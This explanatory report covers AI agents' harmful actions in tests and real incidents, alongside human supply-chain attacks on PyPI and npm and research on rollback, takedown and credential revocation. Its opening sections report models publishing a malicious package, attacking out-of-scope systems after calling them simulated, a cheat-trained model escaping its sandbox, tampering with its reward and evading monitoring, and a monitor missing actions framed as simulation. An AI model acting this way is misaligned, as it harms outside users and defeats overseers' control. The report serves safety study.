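Mythos 5, the model that had published the package on PyPI, stands out in the hacking exercise. Anthropic also describes it as the model most likely to attempt an escape, but Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to, according to the company's own figures. None of the eight models attacked in a third scenario, a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack.

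Anthropic warns against reading the percentages as rates in real use. The auditor was looking for failures, and nobody knows how often a deployed model meets an impossible task with unclear limits. "Severely harmful" also covers acts that vary widely in how permanent their effects are, from lying to a reviewer to publishing a package that strangers could install.

In June 2026 Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour in pre-release tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, though it noted that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions. In the re-enactment, however, Mythos 5 did severe harm about twice as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic had never run a test with a hacking exercise that mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real and had no permitted solution.

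### Changing the evidence that the internet was real

Whenever a model took a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise, it treated the environment or the people in it as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24%, it treated the infrastructure as real but took the people for bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

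Anthropic tested whether the stated belief drove the behaviour by restarting Mythos 5 from two points in the transcript of the real PyPI incident, one while the model was exploring its surroundings and one just before it decided to publish the package. At each point, Anthropic edited the preceding output, for example by adding certificate details that looked real or fake, and let the model continue for five turns.

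At the later point, evidence that the target was real raised the share of continuations in which the model said it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of cases, whether the added evidence looked real, looked fake or was absent. It stopped uploading the package by its original route only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of cases.

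Reminding the model which systems were in scope also worked, but the effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its context, 55% of the time after one turn of its own work, and 40% after three. This makes the encouraging results from prompts that state the limits less reassuring, because the models in the real incidents worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run.

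Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised during its incident that its target was a real company, and further evidence of this made little difference in the replays. It continued against the company's site in about 69% of cases without the evidence and 67% with it. A notice on the site that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, mostly harmless reading of public pages or other data, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero.

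Anthropic also put newer models into the old transcripts for a single turn. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the package, Opus 5 always held back and Mythos 5.1 did so about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 almost never held back in the transcript of an internal research model. The newer models were continuing another model's actions, so these results are weak evidence of what they would do from the start of a task.

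### A model trained on exploitable tasks

Reward hacking is earning reward in training without doing the task properly, for instance by fooling the program that grades the work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes an experiment on the possible effects of reward hacking. Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 environments where models had cheated before or where a review had found that they could. It then placed the model in simulated incidents, some of which drew on the AISI and Hugging Face cases.

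The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated internal and third-party systems. It also tampered with its own reward function and repeatedly tried to get around monitoring so it could cheat. Neither the same model before this training nor several public Claude models behaved as badly. In the simplified Hugging Face scene from September, the variant trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs, with an uncertainty range of roughly 26 to 52%.

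The comparison with the untrained version makes it fairly clear that the training changed the model, but it does not establish that cheating in training caused the real incidents. Anthropic later looked for the source of Mythos 5's behaviour and found no single cause, although it now thinks it was a mistake to leave out some training tasks designed to teach appropriate limits. A version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic trained with more of these tasks averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, compared with 4.1 for the released model. That score measures how a model justifies its actions, so it is only indirect evidence about damage.

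### What simulated tool calls can show

In the AISI test and the August experiment, another language model wrote the replies that would normally come from a website, registry or command. Testers can therefore repeat a dangerous scene hundreds of times without publishing anything, and change one detail while keeping the rest the same. Comparisons between models, or between two versions of a scene, are the most reliable results. The absolute rates depend on how convincing the scene is and how hard the auditor pushes.

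OpenAI measured how convincing its simulator was, using its employees' past coding tasks. It showed a model the original record next to a simulated continuation and asked it to pick the real one. The model picked the simulation 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Even so, mentions of a possible test appeared in Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of simulated runs, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mixture of models. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such remarks in 41 to 51% of Astra's samples in its own tests, depending on reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

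A test exaggerates the danger if the model does harm only when it has correctly recognized a simulation. AISI raises this possibility for Astra but has not settled it. However, Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated when it was on the real internet, so a model's statement that its surroundings are simulated is weak grounds for dismissing what it does there.

Simulated tests also cannot measure how far damage would spread or how long it would last, and more realism would not fix this. A simulated registry has no strangers installing its packages, no mirrors, and no maintainers making their own decisions. A test there can show that a model is willing to publish malware, but not how long the package would stay available, how many machines would run it, or whether any keys it stole would still work a month later. The office and command-line benchmarks have the same limit, because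 the effects of an agent's actions end with the test.

### Snapshots, buffers and recorded reversals

Other researchers assume that agents will sometimes do damage and build systems to reverse it. One way to do this is to restore a snapshot, a saved copy of files and running programs. *AgentRewind* (2026) mentions general snapshot tools, such as CRIU, and a newer one for agents' sandboxes, DeltaBox. AgentRewind restores the environment together with the agent's context, the text the model is working from, so that the two still match. It also keeps a memory of the abandoned attempt, which the agent can use when it tries again.

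*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a system that saves the state of whatever a destructive action is about to change. Fokou tested it by assuming that an attacker had taken over the model completely and sending 280 hostile test cases straight to the system, which blocked 98.9% of them with no false alarms. This result measures prevention, not how well the system restores anything after a harmful action gets through.

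A transaction buffer, like the one in Metere's design, holds a change back until the system applies or discards it. *Cordon* (Zheng Chen, 2026) extends the idea from single actions to whole tasks. Changes to local files stay reversible and outgoing effects wait in a queue until the system has checked how the steps fit together. Chen reports fewer irreversible failures, with modest increases in delay and approval requests.

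Some actions cannot wait in a queue because the agent needs their results before it can continue. An agent registering an account, for example, may first need a working email address from another service. Human approval is the usual alternative, but Metere warns that people who face a prompt for every irreversible action soon approve them all without reading the prompts.

The remaining method for changes on other people's systems is to record how to reverse each change when the agent makes it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes Planarian, a system that takes snapshots of local files and stores a compensating action for every remote change. During a rollback, it carries out the stored actions.

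Rollback can also cause new damage. If a system restores an agent to a point before it sent a payment, the agent may send the payment again. Restoring the old state can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used up. ACRFence, another system in the same comparison, keeps a log of irreversible effects and checks it after every restoration. It works only if someone has correctly identified those effects as irreversible, and the evidence for it so far is a prototype and demonstrations of the attacks.

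*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* concludes that none of these systems removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services. This limit exists because snapshots and buffers depend on control over the only copy of what changed, which is why Metere's definition of a reversible effect excludes emails, public posts and deletions from remote stores.

If an agent published a malicious package on PyPI, restoring a snapshot would reset the sandbox where the agent wrote the package but leave the published copy online. A buffer would let a reviewer stop the upload. A stored compensating action could send the registry a request to withdraw the package, as far as the registry's rules allow, but could not clean the machines that had installed it.

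Someone also has to notice that an action needs to be reversed. Anthropic ran one of its after-the-fact monitors on the PyPI transcript, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's talk of a simulation made them look permitted. When Mythos 5's reasoning was removed from the transcript, the monitor flagged about half.

Whoever does the repair then needs exact details, such as the name and version of the package, the account that published it, and the identifier of each key. Ding and colleagues point out that long-running agents often condense their records into summaries, and that a summary can lose these details while still scoring well on tests of memory. An operator with such a summary might learn that the agent had created a key, but not which key to revoke.

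## Supply-chain attacks by people, and why their effects outlast the attack

Evidence on how harm spreads and lasts has to come from real registries, because a simulated registry has no strangers who might install what an agent publishes. Most of this evidence comes from supply-chain attacks, in which people harm many users by tampering with a component or service those users trust. Registries, build systems and caches handle a malicious package the same way whether a criminal or an AI agent uploaded it.

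The best-known early case is the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most Linux systems. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, became a maintainer, and in early 2024 hid code in two releases that gave secret access to users' computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins had become slightly slower, traced the cause and made it public on 29 March, about five weeks after the first of the two releases. By then the backdoor was mostly in test versions of Linux, whose maintainers soon went back to older releases of xz. But in August 2025 the security company Binarly still found the backdoor in dozens of ready-made system images on Docker Hub, a public store for such images.

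### How the Nx attackers used a flaw that its developers had removed

On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript programs, and of several related packages on npm. The attack, now known as s1ngularity, began with a mistake by Nx's developers. According to their advisory, republished by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, they had added an automatic check on incoming pull requests five days earlier, and a flaw in it let outsiders run commands. Someone pointed out the flaw publicly the same evening, and the developers withdrew the check the next afternoon, believing that this solved the problem.

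However, a repository usually has many branches, which are parallel versions of the code that people work on separately. Some of Nx's old branches still contained the check. The developers later concluded that the attackers had used one of these branches to obtain the token with which Nx published to npm. Each later removal also left something behind:

| What was removed | When (US Eastern time) | What remained |
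|---|---|---|
| The flawed check, from the main branch | 22 August, 3:45 pm | The same check in old branches, until 27 August, 3:14 pm |
| Malicious versions of nx and most related packages | 26 August, 10:44 pm | Two other malicious packages, until 6:20 am the next day, and every installed copy |
| Nx's npm publishing tokens | 26 August, 11:57 pm | GitHub tokens and other credentials stolen from users |
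| Public repositories of stolen data | 27 August, from 5:05 am | Any copies that people had already downloaded |

In *S1ngularity*, the company's post-mortem, Strumpflohner writes that the packages were on npm for four hours. That is right for the main package, but the times in the advisory show that the last two packages to be removed were up for almost twelve hours.

Some victims had never chosen to use Nx. An extension for a popular code editor installed the newest version of the package just to look up its version number, so during those four hours, opening the editor could infect a computer. The advisory also lists AI agents among the less obvious ways packages get installed.

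Once installed, the malware searched the computer for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, then posted what it found in a new public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It also tried to use AI tools on the victim's computer for some of the searching. *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis by the security company Wiz, reports that this worked in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped it.

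### Stolen credentials and the next target

GitHub disabled the public repositories about eight hours after they began to appear, by Wiz's estimate. That was long enough for the attackers or anyone else to copy them, and Wiz advised victims to treat the data as public. Wiz had found more than a thousand working GitHub tokens in the repositories.

More than a day after npm removed the main package, somebody began using the leaked tokens to make victims' private repositories public. In roughly ten hours, this exposed over 5,500 repositories belonging to more than 400 users and organisations. The malware did not have to run again, so a victim who had uninstalled Nx but kept the old GitHub token was still at risk.

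GitHub's quick action also had a drawback, because the repositories were the victims' best record of what they had lost. The advisory tells users to save the file of stolen data before deleting the repository, and to ask GitHub support for the contents if the repository is already gone. Some of the stolen secrets could not be revoked. Nobody can issue a new key for an existing cryptocurrency wallet, so Wiz told owners to move their money to a new wallet immediately.

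Shai-Hulud, a worm (malware that spreads by itself), appeared on npm in September 2025. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm looked for the developer's npm credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. It also copied secrets into public GitHub repositories, as the Nx malware had done. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages that month. Removing a package did not disable the credentials the worm had already stolen, so each victim had to replace their own. A second, larger wave followed in November.

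Stolen credentials also connect the attacks of March 2026. Aqua Security makes Trivy, a tool that scans software for security problems. According to *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026), Aqua had discovered a leak but did not fully replace the exposed credentials. The attackers used their remaining access to take over the Trivy component that other projects run in their build systems. This account comes from a personal website, but Datadog Security Labs, the research arm of a monitoring company, also lists Trivy and Aqua's internal GitHub among the targets the attackers reached before PyPI.

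One of the projects that used Trivy was LiteLLM, which connects programs to AI models from different providers. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the theft became possible. LiteLLM's build system fetched Trivy without specifying a version, so it picked up the malicious one. Every build step shared one environment, which held long-lived keys for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy only needed to read the code, but it could also read the keys.

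The attackers used the keys to publish the malicious litellm versions on 24 March. Three days later they did the same to telnyx, a package for telephone services, and PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine it. LiteLLM's developers replaced their keys, stopped releasing new versions until 30 March, and deleted about 6,000 open branches so that nobody could exploit an old one.

Microsoft may have had a similar problem with credentials. In May 2026, attackers used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of durabletask, one of its Python packages. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June, attackers put information-stealing code into 73 of Microsoft's open-source projects. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, found that the June attackers had used the account of the contributor whose credentials were used in the May attack. The cleanup in May may have missed a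 credential, or the attackers may have stolen credentials from the same person again. Microsoft took some repositories offline to check them, and it notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded the code.

### Code that keeps running after its package is gone

Some malware restarts by itself. One of the two malicious LiteLLM versions added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, and so did both malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's toolkit for building AI agents. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026) points out that the agent-framework malware therefore ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even one that never used the package.

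The Nx malware made a cruder change, adding a line to the terminal's startup settings. When a terminal window opened, the line prompted for the user's password and then shut the computer down. These settings are not part of the Nx package, so users had to find and delete the line themselves.

Official advice after such attacks therefore goes beyond uninstalling the package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) tells affected users to delete the startup file, look for further signs of intrusion and treat every credential on the system as stolen. NHS England (2026) gave English health organisations similar instructions the day after the attack and required them to report any evidence of compromise immediately. Datadog Security Labs warns against checking only whether the package is present.

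Microsoft's instructions are stricter. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026) tells anyone who installed a malicious version to rebuild the environment from a clean copy rather than just revert to an older version of the package. Reverting would replace the package's own files, but the malware could have changed anything else within its reach. Taylor also asks affected users to check their records from 17 November onward for unfamiliar use of any credential the environment could access.

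The two agent-framework versions were on PyPI for less than an hour in total, and nobody has published a count of the computers that installed them. The package normally has about 41,000 downloads a week, or some 240 an hour, so the number is probably far below litellm's 119,000. Read found that the service the attackers used to collect stolen data had recorded at most 50 submissions. That limits the number of victims, but the harm to any one of them could still be serious, because a single submission could contain a working key to a company's cloud systems or to another package.

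### Permission to publish after a version is gone

The attackers uploaded the second agent-framework version 33 minutes after the first, which PyPI had already stopped offering by then, according to SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026). SafeDep, which scans packages for malware, flagged the first version 22 minutes after its upload and the second within four minutes. Fast detection did not end the attack because removing a version does not revoke anyone's permission to publish another.

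SafeDep then noticed that PyPI listed a second maintainer for agent-framework, whose account was created on the day of the attack. The same account could publish to five related projects, and on 18 November it still had access to all six. The creation date suggests that this account uploaded the malware, but PyPI does not show who uploaded a file, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released the record that would identify the uploader.

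Four of the five related projects install automatically with agent-framework. The last clean version, 1.26.0, accepts almost any newer release of those four, so even a user who chose that version could have received malware if the account had published it in any of them. SafeDep found no such releases, and Taylor wrote a week later that the attack had not affected the other packages. Someone cleaning up after an agent would likewise need more than a list of the packages it published, because its account might also have permission to change other packages.

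Microsoft also closed the public repository that holds agent-framework's source code, although the malicious code was only in the published packages. Taylor described this as a precaution and said on 25 November that the repository would stay closed until Microsoft was confident that reopening it was safe. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026), a report from 1 December, gave no reopening date. Although the attack lasted less than an hour, developers who had never installed either version lost access to the repository.

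### Old versions in caches and pinned dependencies

Developers can pin a dependency by telling the installer to use one exact version. A lockfile does this for all of a program's dependencies. Pinning protected many people in these attacks. For example, LiteLLM's official Docker image used pinned versions, so the malicious releases never reached customers who ran it.

Pinning can also preserve malware. If a project updated its lockfile during an attack, the file specifies the malicious version for every later install. PyPI no longer supplies that version, but a company's internal mirror or a cache on the developer's computer might. A container image bundles a program with everything it needs to run, so an image built during the attack contains the malware until someone rebuilds it, and every computer that starts the image gets a copy.

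Taylor's list of places to check includes all of these and the logs of automatic builds. Nx's developers separately asked anyone running an internal registry to delete the malicious versions from it.

Anyone who searches old logs needs to know when the malicious version was available, but the published times can conflict. LiteLLM reported a window of about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC, whereas PyPI reported 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI keeps the upload records and imposed the quarantine. A company that searched only the first 40 minutes could therefore miss an infected machine. LiteLLM advises everyone who installed or upgraded the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

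As a simple defence, PyPI suggests setting installers to ignore any version less than, for example, three days old. The malicious versions of Nx, LiteLLM and agent-framework were available for less time than that, as was the package that Anthropic's model published, so the delay would have blocked them. It would not have stopped the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for weeks. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI recommends combining it with a tool that checks for known vulnerabilities and lets the fixes through.

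### What carries over to agents

These attackers wanted their access to last. They hid malware in startup files, gave it names that looked like ordinary diagnostics, and published again when PyPI removed their first attempt. An agent that uploads a package as a step in a task has no obvious need to do any of this, and what it leaves may be easier to remove. After the run ends, usually nobody resists the cleanup either, although later agents can continue an earlier agent's work, as in AISI's case.

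Other kinds of persistence don't depend on what anyone intended. A mirror keeps its copy of an upload whether the upload was accidental or deliberate, and a leaked token works until someone revokes it. The closest parallel to an agent's accident is probably the first stage of the Nx case, before any attacker was involved. Well-meaning developers added faulty code, corrected it within a day, and overlooked the copies in old branches. An agent that contributes to a shared project could easily do the same.

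An accident can also give an attacker an opening. Anyone could have read the stolen GitHub tokens while they were public, so Wiz could not say whether the people who used them had also planted the malware. If an agent carelessly posts a working key publicly, whoever finds it may use it to get in and try to keep their access.

The numbers from human attacks apply less well to agents. People who attack established packages choose popular ones, and the malware reaches everyone who updates automatically. PyPI notes that most of the malware it receives is in newly created packages, whose authors have to trick people into installing them. A package that an agent publishes under a new name is more like these, so 15 computers is a more realistic guide to its reach than 119,000 downloads. An agent could reach more computers if it obtained the credentials of an established project or persuaded a maintainer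 to accept its code. Astra tried to persuade maintainers in AISI's simulated exercises, much as Jia Tan had done with xz.

A package's popularity also helps defenders, because someone soon notices an attack. PyPI received 13 reports about litellm, the first 79 minutes after the upload. Obscure packages have fewer users to report problems, so they may not typically be removed within hours.

An agent's operator should also know more than the victims of these attacks did. Nx's developers did not work out how the attackers got in until the afternoon after the attack, partly because the attackers had deleted some traces. Read could not confirm how the attackers gained access to agent-framework. An operator that keeps a complete log of a run can look up what the agent published and which keys it used. But the operator cannot tell from the log who later installed a published package, or which mirrors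 and images still contain it.

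## How long malicious packages and leaked credentials remain usable

How long an agent's malicious package stays dangerous depends on how soon somebody notices it, how quickly the registry removes it, and how long copies survive elsewhere. Researchers have measured all three, almost entirely for packages that people uploaded on purpose. Any credential that the package exposes has a separate lifetime, which is often much longer.

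### From upload to removal

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) identified 469 malicious packages that attackers had published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for the Ruby language) between 2015 and 2019, and obtained the code of 174. For those 174, the mean time from upload to public advisory was 209 days and the median was 67. The longest gap, 1,216 days, was for an npm package whose attacker had taken over an abandoned project. The 174 may not be typical, since archives had more time to save a package that stayed up for months.

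*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 28% of the 861 malicious PyPI packages for which dates were available went undiscovered for more than two months.

PyPI's *Safety and security engineer year in review* (2024) says the time malware stayed live had fallen from months and days to hours and minutes. For the following year, PyPI (2025) reported handling more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% of them within 4 hours, 92% within 24 hours and the slowest within 4 days. But these times start when somebody reports a package, so they exclude the time it was up before then. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service and was on PyPI from March 2021 until November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

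Malicious releases of established packages have the shortest lifetimes. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used a stolen token or account to publish malicious versions of an existing package. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none is known to have stayed online for more than 2.5 days. Some of the removal times are upper bounds, and one is missing.

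| Source | Sample | Period measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohm and colleagues | 174 packages on three registries, 2015–2019 | Upload to public advisory | Median 67 days, mean 209 |
| Guo and colleagues | 861 packages on PyPI | Upload to discovery | More than two months for 28% |
| PyPI | More than 2,000 reports in 2025 | Report to resolution | Within 4 hours for 66% |
| Santos-Grueiro | 41 releases in 12 attacks, 2018–2026 | Time online | Median 3.1 hours |

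The two studies sampled different kinds of packages, so their figures don't show that the typical lifetime has fallen from 67 days to 3 hours. Most of the packages in the 2020 study were new ones with names that resembled popular packages, whereas Santos-Grueiro's sample contains only established packages. A new package from an agent is more like those in the older sample, although PyPI would now handle it faster once somebody reported it.

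PyPI's workload is also growing. In April 2026, PyPI reported 700 to 800 new projects a day, about twice the 2025 average.

### Malware that nobody has found

All these figures cover only detected malware. A package that steals data unnoticed has no removal date, so the averages exclude it and are probably too short.

*MalGuard* (2025) tested a detection tool on the 64,348 packages uploaded to PyPI over five weeks around the start of 2025. Of the 144 packages the tool flagged, 113 were confirmed as malicious and 31 were false alarms, mostly harmless test uploads. PyPI removed 109 of the malicious packages after the researchers reported them.

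*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) tested several scanners on known malware. GuardDog, one of the better ones, caught 94% of the malicious packages in the main test set but only 68% of those in a newer set. Even the lower figure may overstate how much malware GuardDog catches in practice, because both sets contain only packages that somebody had already identified as malicious.

Counts of malicious packages also vary by source. The security company ReversingLabs detected 1,575 malicious packages on PyPI in 2024 and 891 in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026). PyPI handled more than twice that many reports in 2025. Both numbers can be right because several people may report the same package and some reports are mistaken. The drop in detections could mean either that attackers uploaded less malware or that ReversingLabs found less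 of it.

### Copies on mirrors and proxies

Guo and colleagues also looked for 2,035 malicious packages on 14 PyPI mirrors, mostly in China. Tsinghua University's mirror had 1,661 (82%), while the cloud company Aliyun's had five. The 82% is probably too high for malware in general. When a package was no longer on PyPI, the researchers looked for its code on mirrors, including Tsinghua's, so packages that were also missing from the mirrors were less likely to enter the sample.

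Of the 861 packages with download records, people or programs kept downloading 622 (72%) for longer after their discovery than the packages had existed before it. In 40% of cases, downloads continued for more than two months after discovery.

Mirrors copy the registry at intervals, and some mirroring software does not copy deletions. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that PyPI also sent mirrors no formal notice when it removed malware. The study found more than 1,000 malicious packages on five mirrors in 2024, 781 of them on Tsinghua's. Beijing Foreign Studies University's mirror had only 9, compared with 1,638 in the earlier study. The two studies searched for different packages, but a difference that large suggests that someone had removed malware from the mirror. The status markers that PyPI now publishes should make such removals easier for mirrors that check them.

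Researchers benefit from the copies of malicious packages that remain on mirrors after registries remove them. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) searched 23 mirrors for such copies. From the mirrors and other sources, it obtained the code of 9,141 of 23,730 malicious packages.

Programmers who use the Go language often publish their code on GitHub, and others usually download it through a proxy that Google runs. The proxy keeps old versions so that programs can still be built if the original repository disappears. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) investigated a campaign in which attackers republished legitimate Go code with malware added. They examined 12.3 million entries in the proxy's index and found 2,289 malicious versions. At least 99.4% of those no longer on GitHub could still be downloaded from the proxy.

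After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 versions and GitHub removed 684 repositories. The proxy's copies can therefore be removed, but taking down the original does not remove them.

In the same study, Bae and Yagemann had first searched GitHub by hand and found 2,113 malicious repositories, only 390 of which matched anything in the proxy results. Some of the others may never have reached the proxy, but an investigator who searched only one of the two places would have missed most of the campaign.

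### What the removal tools do

PyPI's main emergency measure is quarantine, which it introduced in August 2024 to block a project's uploads and downloads. PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) explains that PyPI keeps the files, so an administrator can inspect them and lift the quarantine if the report was wrong. Administrators quarantined about 140 projects in the first few months. They lifted the quarantine on one after its owner fixed a breach of the rules, and removed the rest.

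Quarantine applies to a whole project. If an attacker adds one bad release to a popular package, quarantining the project also blocks every clean release, at least for a while.

Quarantine can now start automatically when enough trusted reporters flag a project. This happened with telnyx in March 2026, but the quarantine began 1 hour and 57 minutes after the first report, compared with 1 hour and 12 minutes for litellm. Automation is most useful when administrators are away. One removal in 2024 took about 100 hours because the report arrived over a holiday weekend.

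Deletion removes the project from PyPI's database. PyPI often blocks the name as well, so that nobody can reuse it. Because deletion is very hard to reverse, PyPI prefers to quarantine the project first.

Yanking is a milder measure that applies to a single release. Installers skip a yanked release when choosing a version, but still install it for anyone who requests that exact version. Yanking suits a release with a bug because it doesn't break programs that depend on that release. It works poorly against malware because a project whose lockfile names the malicious version will keep installing it.

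On npm, the rules about the first 72 hours and later downloads limit what publishers can withdraw themselves, but npm can still remove malware. When it does, it can put an empty placeholder under the same name, which keeps anyone else from taking the name.

Placeholders also protect users of AI models, which sometimes recommend packages that no longer exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports that models suggested the names of 13 malicious npm packages that npm had replaced with placeholders, so anyone who followed one of these suggestions would have installed an empty package. The models also suggested the names of ten malicious packages that were gone from PyPI. They also invented names, which had no such protection. Within six months, people had registered about 1% of the invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

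The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, keeps a public list of malicious packages. A company can check whether it already has any on its computers by automatically comparing the list with its lockfiles, caches and mirrors. OSV distributes the entries in a standard format. Each entry gives the registry, the package's name and the affected versions, and some include digital fingerprints of the files.

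A record of a malicious package may be incomplete at first. OSV's *MAL-2026-12312* (2026) concerns an npm package that lets a remote server control a coding agent on the user's computer. The record's sources listed two versions on 5 August and 31 by the next day. A company that checked only on 5 August could have missed any of the other 29.

Whether a package is malicious can also be a matter of judgement. According to one source in the record, the package's remote control matches its advertised purpose and works only if the user starts it. According to another, any computer with the package should be treated as fully compromised.

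### Why removing litellm quickly was not enough

The litellm attack shows how much harm can happen before even a fast removal. There were 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, an average of about 780 a minute. If the rate was steady, about 62,000 had already happened when the first report arrived after 79 minutes, so an immediate quarantine would have prevented only about half of the total.

The malware ran during installation, so even a developer who installed litellm and never used it could have their credentials stolen. Most malicious packages work this way. Ohm and colleagues found that 56% of the malicious packages they studied ran on installation, and Guo and colleagues found the same for 69% of 846 malicious PyPI packages.

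PyPI did not report how many credentials the litellm attackers obtained, but the second wave of the Shai-Hulud worm gives a rough idea of what installing a malicious package can expose. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyses data that the worm took from 6,943 machines and reports 33,185 different secrets. At least 3,760 of them still worked, or about one for every two machines. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking serious.

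If only one in a hundred litellm downloads came from machines like these, the attackers would have collected about 640 working credentials, and PyPI's quarantine would not have disabled any of them.

The one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess, because download counts are a poor measure of how many computers ran the code. Security scanners and mirrors download new packages without installing them, and a build system may install the same package many times a day. Guo and colleagues traced 81% of malicious downloads to pip, Python's standard installer, 14% to a library that scripts use to fetch files, and 5% to mirroring, but many of the pip downloads are automated too. For an obscure package, scanners and mirrors could easily account for most of the total. The count can also be too low, since a company's internal mirror may download a package once and pass it on to hundreds of computers.

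PyPI suggests waiting before installing new releases as a defence. Santos-Grueiro also calculated that a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41 malicious releases in the sample, and a seven-day delay would have kept out 40.

### How long leaked credentials keep working

*How Bad Can It Git?* (Meli, McNiece and Reaves, 2019), an early large study of secrets on GitHub, found leaked keys in more than 100,000 repositories. About two weeks after the researchers spotted a batch of new leaks, 81% of the secrets were still there. They didn't try to use the keys, so the study doesn't show how many still worked.

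GitGuardian does test them. It scans public changes on GitHub and, for many services, can check whether a key is still valid. These are the results of its latest checks on secrets that worked when it found them:

| Year found | Still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

GitGuardian last checked the secrets from 2022 in January 2026. Nearly 70% had still worked a year earlier, and that share fell by only about six percentage points over the year. By contrast, 23% of the secrets from 2025 were already invalid. Owners who revoke a leaked key usually seem to do so early, and a key that survives the first year will probably survive several more. If the 2022 keys kept failing at the same rate, half of the remaining ones would still work in 2033.

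The figures probably overstate how long leaked credentials last in general. The sample excludes keys that owners revoked before GitGuardian first tested them, as well as keys for services that GitGuardian cannot check. The company estimates that about 10% of working secrets are low-risk, such as keys for test systems, and owners may have had little reason to revoke those.

Ignorance of a leak only partly explains why credentials remain usable. In 2025, GitGuardian sent 2.5 million emails alerting people to secrets it had found in material they had published.

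### Automatic revocation

Code-hosting sites can have some leaked keys revoked without waiting for the owner. GitHub scans public repositories for text that matches the known format of a service's keys. When it finds a match, it notifies the service, which may revoke the key immediately or warn its owner. PyPI, for example, revokes its own tokens when GitHub finds them in public code. GitHub's push protection feature can also block a key before the user publishes it.

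This works only for keys with a recognisable format. In 2025, about 45% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian found were passwords and other text that it could not link to a particular service. Keys for new services are also a problem, because adding their formats to scanners takes time. GitGuardian found 113,000 leaked keys for the AI company DeepSeek that year.

Among GitGuardian's business customers, 28% of credential leaks occurred only outside code repositories, in places such as chat and project-tracking tools. A scan of public code would not find a key that an agent pasted into a support ticket.

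### Rotating credentials

Rotating a credential means creating a new one, installing it everywhere the old one was used, and then revoking the old one. Finding every place is usually the hardest part. On the machines that Shai-Hulud infected, each working secret appeared in about eight places. Other copies may be in container images or held by outside suppliers. If the owner misses a copy, the program using it stops working when the old credential is revoked. GitGuardian says many teams therefore don't rotate leaked credentials.

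An attacker can return if a project doesn't replace all of its exposed credentials. In the 2024 attack on ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision, the attackers released the first two malicious versions through the project's own build system. Santos-Grueiro notes that they published two more with a token that nobody had revoked.

Revoking a stolen token may not stop a thief who controls the account that issued it, because the thief can create another. Among the 41 releases in Santos-Grueiro's sample, attackers published 20 with a stolen token alone and 21 from an account they had taken over. Some registries let a project refuse all uploads that use tokens, which would have blocked the first 20 releases but none of the other 21.

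Short-lived tokens make much of this work unnecessary. More than 50,000 PyPI projects had adopted them by the end of 2025, but only a little over 20% of that year's uploads used them. They don't help if an attacker controls the build system that requests them. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 malicious versions of 46 npm packages that attackers had published this way.

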